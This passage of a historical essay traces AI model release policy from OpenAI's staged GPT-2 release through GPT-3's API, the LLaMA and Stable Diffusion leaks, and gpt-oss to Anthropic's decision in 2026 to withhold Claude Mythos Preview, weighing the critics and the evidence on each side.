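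OpenAI could also have tracked the few people who had publicly announced plans to misuse GPT-2. If they had returned after 5 November with working tools built on the full model, that would have been direct evidence that they had been waiting for it. Solaiman and colleagues published their final report alongside the full model, so it could not cover the following months, when those people could use the model.

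## Later releases and later judgements, 2020 to 2026

In August 2019, OpenAI's policy staff wrote that staged release, combined with sharing among partners, would probably become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", VentureBeat reported. But OpenAI never again published a language model size by size over several months, and few other laboratories tried it. The large laboratories more often kept the weights private and let people use the models on company servers.

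### Google, Microsoft and Facebook hold models back

For a while, though, companies did become more cautious, as cases collected by Shevlane show. Facebook and Harvard researchers who studied detection in June 2019 trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and did not publish it. In January 2020, Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but withheld the weights, citing safety and bias. A month later, Microsoft announced the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG and also withheld the weights. For another chatbot, Microsoft published the weights but left out the short piece of code that turns the model's probabilities into replies. The omission can't have stopped many people, since one of the researchers linked to replacements that others had written.

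Shevlane attributes this caution partly to companies having managers who can block a release, and lawyers, policy staff and press officers who worry about bad publicity. Cameron, the OpenAI employee he interviewed, thought OpenAI had publicised the harms of AI enough to change what companies feared from the press. But Cameron was also Shevlane's source for the motives of Microsoft and Nvidia, and he had an incentive to believe that his own project had been influential. The researchers who built these models did not give Shevlane interviews.

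The clearest evidence comes from two smaller companies in 2019, and it suggests that they held back out of courtesy. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair for the company to release a large model first, after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that it expected OpenAI to release its own soon anyway. Companies will extend that courtesy for a few months, but they are less likely to do so when a delay is open-ended and a lot of money is at stake.

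### GPT-3 and the API

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months, and it also avoided attention this time. It published no blog post, and Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had thought it responsible to publish "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. OpenAI had therefore given the public a much more prominent warning about GPT-2, the weaker model.

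In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, which let other people's programs send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. A second employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

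The API began less deliberately than this suggests. Staff had enjoyed using GPT-2 as a chatbot in their internal messaging app, so early in 2020 they built a service for trying out GPT-3, and then realized they might be able to sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron mentioned a "slight incentive to try and make some money". OpenAI might well have launched the API even if it had published all of GPT-2 in February 2019. The delay may have had the smaller effect of making staff more willing to see commercial hosting as a safety measure.

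Journalists drew the connection more crudely. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'* was about a service running on GPT-3, but the quoted phrase came from coverage of GPT-2.

### Why a hosted model is easier to control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read what people type, refuse some requests, limit how much text an account generates, and close accounts. If it discovers a new kind of abuse, it can change its filters for every user at once. A developer that delays releasing a model's weights has complete control over the model until the release and none afterwards. Shevlane adds that hosting lets a company block one dangerous use and allow the rest, whereas OpenAI in 2019 could only withhold or publish a whole model.

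Suppose abusers with unrestricted use of a model would run 1,000 harmful campaigns a month. One laboratory withholds the weights for nine months and then publishes them. Another offers an API from the first day, takes two months to notice the abuse, and stops 80% of it from then on.

| Months since announcement | Total campaigns, API from the start | Total campaigns, weights after nine months |
|---|---|---|
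| 9 | 3,400 | 0 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 24 | 6,400 | 15,000 |

The delay does better than the API for about thirteen months, then falls further and further behind. But the API keeps its advantage only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, because people whose accounts the company closed can then download that model.

GPT-3 was harder to reproduce than GPT-2. Training it took over a hundred times as much computation, and when Shevlane finished writing in February 2022, nobody had published a comparable model. That July, BigScience, an open project of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a model of about the same size. OpenAI's lead, counted from the GPT-3 paper, was therefore about 26 months, compared with just over six for GPT-2. Shevlane concluded that GPT-2 had been too easy to reproduce for a staged release to work well. He also thought the staged release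 would have been stronger if outside researchers had had a better way to study the model. An API partly provides this, because researchers can test a hosted model without holding a copy that somebody could steal. However, they can't examine its parameters, and the company decides what they may do.

Connor Leahy, who had given up his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2, helped found the volunteer group EleutherAI in 2020. It published open models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, and Leahy argued that safety researchers needed such models to work on. He worried far more about what OpenAI had taught its competitors. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, researchers thought it silly to just build bigger models, and that OpenAI had "torched all of that". He considered this potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

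If Leahy is right, the argument over GPT-2 should have been partly about the paper, not just the weights. OpenAI published the paper on the first day of the delay, and it showed that performance rose steadily with model size. Withholding the weights could slow down spammers, but it did not stop other laboratories from learning that larger models were worth building.

### Rules for publishing, and a board to apply them

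The Partnership on AI's work on publication norms, which OpenAI had helped to start in 2019, led to a set of recommendations on 6 May 2021. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI named GPT-2's staged release as a recent pilot, alongside a rule at the 2020 NeurIPS conference that researchers must discuss the broader impact of their work. It made two recommendations to each of three groups:

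- Researchers should disclose more in their papers and treat the consequences of their work as a normal subject of discussion.
- Research managers should review possible consequences earlier in a project and praise people who find bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

These are sensible habits, but the hard questions for a laboratory with a finished model are who may use it and when. The habits would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to withhold the 774-million-parameter model in August 2019, or what evidence should change its mind.

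An earlier trial had also shown how little an outsider can learn from a private review. Salesforce consulted the Partnership before releasing its CTRL model, and the Partnership sent it a list of questions, such as how the research might have changed society in twenty years' time. Salesforce's researchers answered them with an in-house ethics team and sent back a summary of their conclusions. According to Shevlane, they told him the answers were confidential, and the Partnership's staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The staff never recommended releasing the model, and nobody consulted the Partnership's member organisations. The staff asked Salesforce to make this clearer in its paper, because the draft gave an impression of wider consultation.

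Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a more independent arrangement in May 2022. A developer would announce which models it could share, and researchers would apply to a review board, explaining what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would handle the risks. The board would advise the developer. Access could widen in stages as people learned more about a model.

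Such a board would have fixed a weakness of the 2019 release, when OpenAI alone chose the four partners who could study the full model. A critic with a good proposal would have had somewhere to apply. But the developer would still have made the final decision, so the board could have embarrassed a reluctant company but not compelled it. The major laboratories did not set one up. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) wrote that there was still no standards body for release decisions and nobody responsible for bringing the laboratories together.

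### Two leaks, and a classification of releases

Stability AI tried a form of staged release in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. It first offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. That left almost no time for serious research on the model's social effects, which she thought usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

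In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. In March, a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 and put a demonstration online. The group took it down within days because of its cost and the false statements it produced. Meta could not withdraw the leaked LLaMA weights, and in July it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

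Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each group that receives the weights has a 1% chance of letting them leak during the delay, the chance of no leak is about 96% with OpenAI's four partners, 74% with the thirty or so teams that received the largest Grover, and less than 1% with 500 groups. A laboratory that distributes weights to researchers therefore has to choose between fairness and secrecy. OpenAI's small, slow partnership programme excluded many good researchers, but it kept the full GPT-2 from leaking.

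Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, so she was judging a method that she had helped to run. She sorted releases into six levels, from closed to open:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most read about the model | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Get larger or freer versions over time | GPT-2 |
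| Hosted | Use the model through a website or chat program | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Connect their own programs to it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Get the training text and code as well | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Her list helps show how many options lie between secrecy and publication. For example, OpenAI could have let people use the full GPT-2 on its own servers in February 2019. "Staged" fits the list awkwardly because it describes a timetable, and a staged release can begin at almost any of the other levels and end at another, as Stability AI intended with Stable Diffusion. Solaiman treats restricting who may apply as a separate choice, which makes sense because a company can limit both an API and a download to selected people.

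Solaiman also plotted the prominent models released from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had been mostly open until GPT-2 and increasingly closed afterwards. This looks like what the EFF warned of in 2019, that large companies might start to think secrecy acceptable. But over the same years models also became much more expensive to train and could earn money, which gave companies a strong reason to keep them private. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained more open. If GPT-2 had just made researchers comfortable with secrecy, they would have restricted access to the small models as well.

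### Jack Clark changes his mind

Jack Clark, who defended the decision in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. In June 2024, he looked back at the delay in *GPT2, Five Years On*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI. It is the most detailed criticism of the decision from anyone who took part in it.

Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the harm was smaller than he had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models so far was publishing cheap, low-quality writing to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He concluded that people who work on AI can often tell what will become possible, but are bad at predicting its timing, scale and severity.

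He thought OpenAI was wrong to ask what an evil version of itself would do, since few groups have an AI laboratory's skill and money, and abuse grew only after programs such as ChatGPT made language models easy to use. This criticism is slightly unfair to his former colleagues, because Solaiman and colleagues had written in 2019 that an easy-to-use service might matter more than a larger model. By then, however, OpenAI had already justified the delay by the size of the model.

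Clark also regretted how few experiments OpenAI had run. For instance, OpenAI had said that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others but had not tested this. He thought the study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones had helped, because it gave the discussion a fact to start from. That study came from the partnership with Cornell, months after the announcement.

He suspected that the delay led to more copies of GPT-2, because it made more people want to prove OpenAI wrong. He gave OpenGPT-2, Salesforce's CTRL and Grover as examples.

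OpenGPT-2 fits the claim well. Gokaslan and Cohen called their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and nobody would have needed their copy if the original had been available. Grover does not fit, because its team wanted to study fake news and followed OpenAI in releasing the smaller versions first. Chip companies also had reasons to encourage large models. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's TPUs, and Nvidia wanted people to train such models on its processors.

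Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in private. On 1 October 2022 he emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time, so his prediction was not tested. Willison (2026) published the passage after it came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

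Even if Clark and Altman are right, their point counts only partly against the delay. Extra copying could have shortened the lead time the delay provided, but an immediate release would have provided none. The lasting drawback would be that more people had learned to train large models.

Clark's final argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. He doubled the usual estimate of GPT-2's training cost to $100,000, and put the cost of the same training in 2024 at $500 at most. A month later, Karpathy trained a full-size model for $672, close to Clark's figure. The argument is a good one against keeping a model like GPT-2 secret for years, but it is weak against a nine-month delay.

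Clark drew broad political conclusions from this. He had become wary of licences for AI developers and of rules that make it harder to publish large open models, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still stood by OpenAI's 2019 call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do. One company's overestimate of one model's danger is weak evidence for a general suspicion of regulation, and Clark had an interest in opposing such rules because Anthropic would have had to obey them. His criticism of the evidence for the GPT-2 decision is more persuasive because it went against his own interest.

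### OpenAI publishes weights again

OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, almost six years after GPT-2. It released two gpt-oss models on the same day, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. A few months earlier, the researcher Nathan Lambert had welcomed the plan in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* and quoted Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, on the reasons for it. Lightcap said customers wanted to adapt a model to specific tasks, run it on their own premises and keep full control of their data, which an API does not allow.

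Lightcap also listed GPT-2, along with the speech-recognition program Whisper, among the things OpenAI had released to the open-source community. By 2025, the company was presenting the model it was most famous for withholding as an example of its openness. Both descriptions are accurate, since OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 and released it that November.

In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests, explaining that nobody could take the weights back after release. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's staff then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer hacking. They found that it still fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

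This test was more useful than the ones OpenAI relied on in November 2019, which compared the credibility of news stories from unaltered models of different sizes. A serious abuser with access to the weights would start by altering the model. By 2025 OpenAI also had a written threshold, so outsiders could at least ask whether the model had passed it, although the company still chose the threshold and ran the test itself. Withholding gpt-oss would also have protected the public less by then because, as Lambert noted, open models had already caught up with GPT-4.

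### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic revived the comparison with GPT-2 on 7 April 2026, when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in the model's test scores. The company mainly worried that the model could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic wanted to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems.

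Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* said that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for public release since GPT-2. This overlooks some less publicized cases, such as Voicebox, a model that imitates voices, which Meta withheld in 2023, citing the risk of misuse. The claim is more accurate if limited to companies' leading language models.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
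|---|---|---|
| Danger | Deceptive text in large quantities | Attacks on flaws in software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of text | Thousands of reported flaws and working attacks |
| First outside test | Credibility survey by partners, published in August | British government institute, the same month |
| Early access | A few journalists, later four research partners | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations |
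| Can defenders repair the weakness? | No | Yes, one flaw at a time |
| What followed | Weights for everyone after nine months | Public access with safeguards after two months |

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* stresses that the evidence was much better this time than in 2019. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic's previous model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times.

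Most of these results came from Anthropic, but the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Scientific American reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, because the targets had hardly any defences.

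A delay is also more useful here than it was in 2019, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws in their products, and Anthropic's partners could use Mythos itself to look for more. In mid-April, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed. The obvious measure of this delay's value is how many of those flaws programmers had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the time the public got a similar model in June.

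Others could still approach Mythos's abilities on their own. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. That result is weaker than it sounds, because finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it. But it raises Howard's question about GPT-2, whether withholding one model makes much difference when similar ones exist. Schneier also noted that OpenAI had restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber, and argued that such decisions should not belong to a single company, because Anthropic, with limited staff and money, would miss things, and the people harmed would have had no say.

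### Did GPT-2 set the precedent?

The evidence that laboratories deliberately followed the example of GPT-2's release comes mostly from 2019 and 2020, when Hugging Face, AI21 and the Grover team all referred to OpenAI's decision and Robin connected it with the API. Anthropic cited Mythos's hacking abilities and the needs of defenders as its reasons for restricting the model. The comparison with GPT-2 came from journalists and commentators.

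The people involved are a more plausible link than the procedure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the GPT-2 announcement, as did his sister Daniela and Clark, who also co-founded the company. They may have learned from the GPT-2 release to gather evidence first and bring in partners early, which would support the argument that it was a low-stakes rehearsal. But computer-security researchers had been giving defenders advance warning for decades, and Anthropic could have taken the idea from them.

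According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen was nearly right in 2019 when she suggested that the staged release might set a useful precedent. It says the industry rejected withholding and chose to test models, add safeguards and then release them, until withholding returned with Mythos. This account of what laboratories did is accurate enough, but they may not have done it because of GPT-2. A company that sells access to a model needs to prevent embarrassing uses of it, whatever OpenAI did in 2019.

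### Did GPT-2 make later warnings harder to believe?

Some AI researchers worried about false alarms even before Mythos. Shevlane quotes one who wrote in 2020, without referring to GPT-2 in particular, that people would stop taking researchers seriously if they raised the prospect of human-level AI at every breakthrough. By 2026, GPT-2 had become the standard example of a false alarm. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* said that concerns about the model had "seemed somewhat overblown" by the time it was released, and attributed the words "too dangerous to release" to Dario Amodei. OpenAI never used that phrase in its announcement, so the damage to its reputation comes partly from a misquotation.

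Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, made the harshest version of the charge. He had been fairly mild in April, when he wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the group of partners was probably a good thing, though he considered self-regulation too little and too late. After Anthropic released a Mythos-class model with safeguards in June, he wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the same people had been "running literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "scare, hype, release". He pointed to the names on the 2019 announcement and to the rise in Anthropic's valuation after the warning.

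Marcus is right about the names and that a company profits when people think its product is dangerously powerful. But an honest warning can also raise a company's valuation. He also leaves out what happened between the warning and the release. Anthropic had said in April that it intended to make such models widely available after testing safeguards on a less risky one, so the June release was not in itself a change of mind. Anthropic also did not release the weights. A stronger objection would be that the safeguards were too weak, or that two months was too short to finish them, but Marcus did not try to show either.

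The Economist drew a different lesson from the same history. Its April article, which Mint republished as *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?*, begins with GPT-2 and tells readers not to dismiss Amodei's warnings this time. A Greek version on the news site LiFO gives two main reasons: the flaws Mythos had found were serious, and other large companies, including Anthropic's rival Google, had joined the effort to repair them. The flaws are much better evidence than the companies' involvement, because Google had good reason to accept early access to a tool for checking its own software, whether or not it thought the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed.

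Regulators evidently took notice of the warning. According to Scientific American, German banks consulted the authorities about Mythos within days, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. If GPT-2 had ruined the credibility of AI companies in general, these institutions would have waited longer. The GPT-2 episode seems to have given sceptics an easy comparison but had little effect on the people who had to act.

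Observers still disagree about which of the two decisions was better justified. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) wrote that GPT-2 was held back for presumed dangers, before anyone knew its full abilities, whereas Mythos was held back because of its abilities. Max Woolf, who wrote a popular program for fine-tuning GPT-2, took the opposite view in a Hacker News discussion that June. He thought caution was fairer in 2019, when fluent machine-written text was completely new, and called the claim that Mythos was dangerous a marketing gimmick.

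Woolf has a point about ignorance, since a laboratory that does not know what its model can do has more to learn by waiting. But this justifies a delay only if the delay helps produce that knowledge, and most of OpenAI's 2019 studies did not depend on the delay. With Mythos, people outside Anthropic could check from the start whether a reported flaw in OpenBSD existed.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes answering the danger with ever-tighter limits on access, because they would leave the technology in too few hands. EFF raised a similar objection in 2019, but it applies more strongly to Mythos. Students who wanted the full GPT-2 had to wait until November 2019, and after that nobody could take it away from them. A company that cannot get into Anthropic's programme has to defend its software without a tool that its larger competitors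 already have. Even after public release, Anthropic decides who may use the model, for what and at what price.
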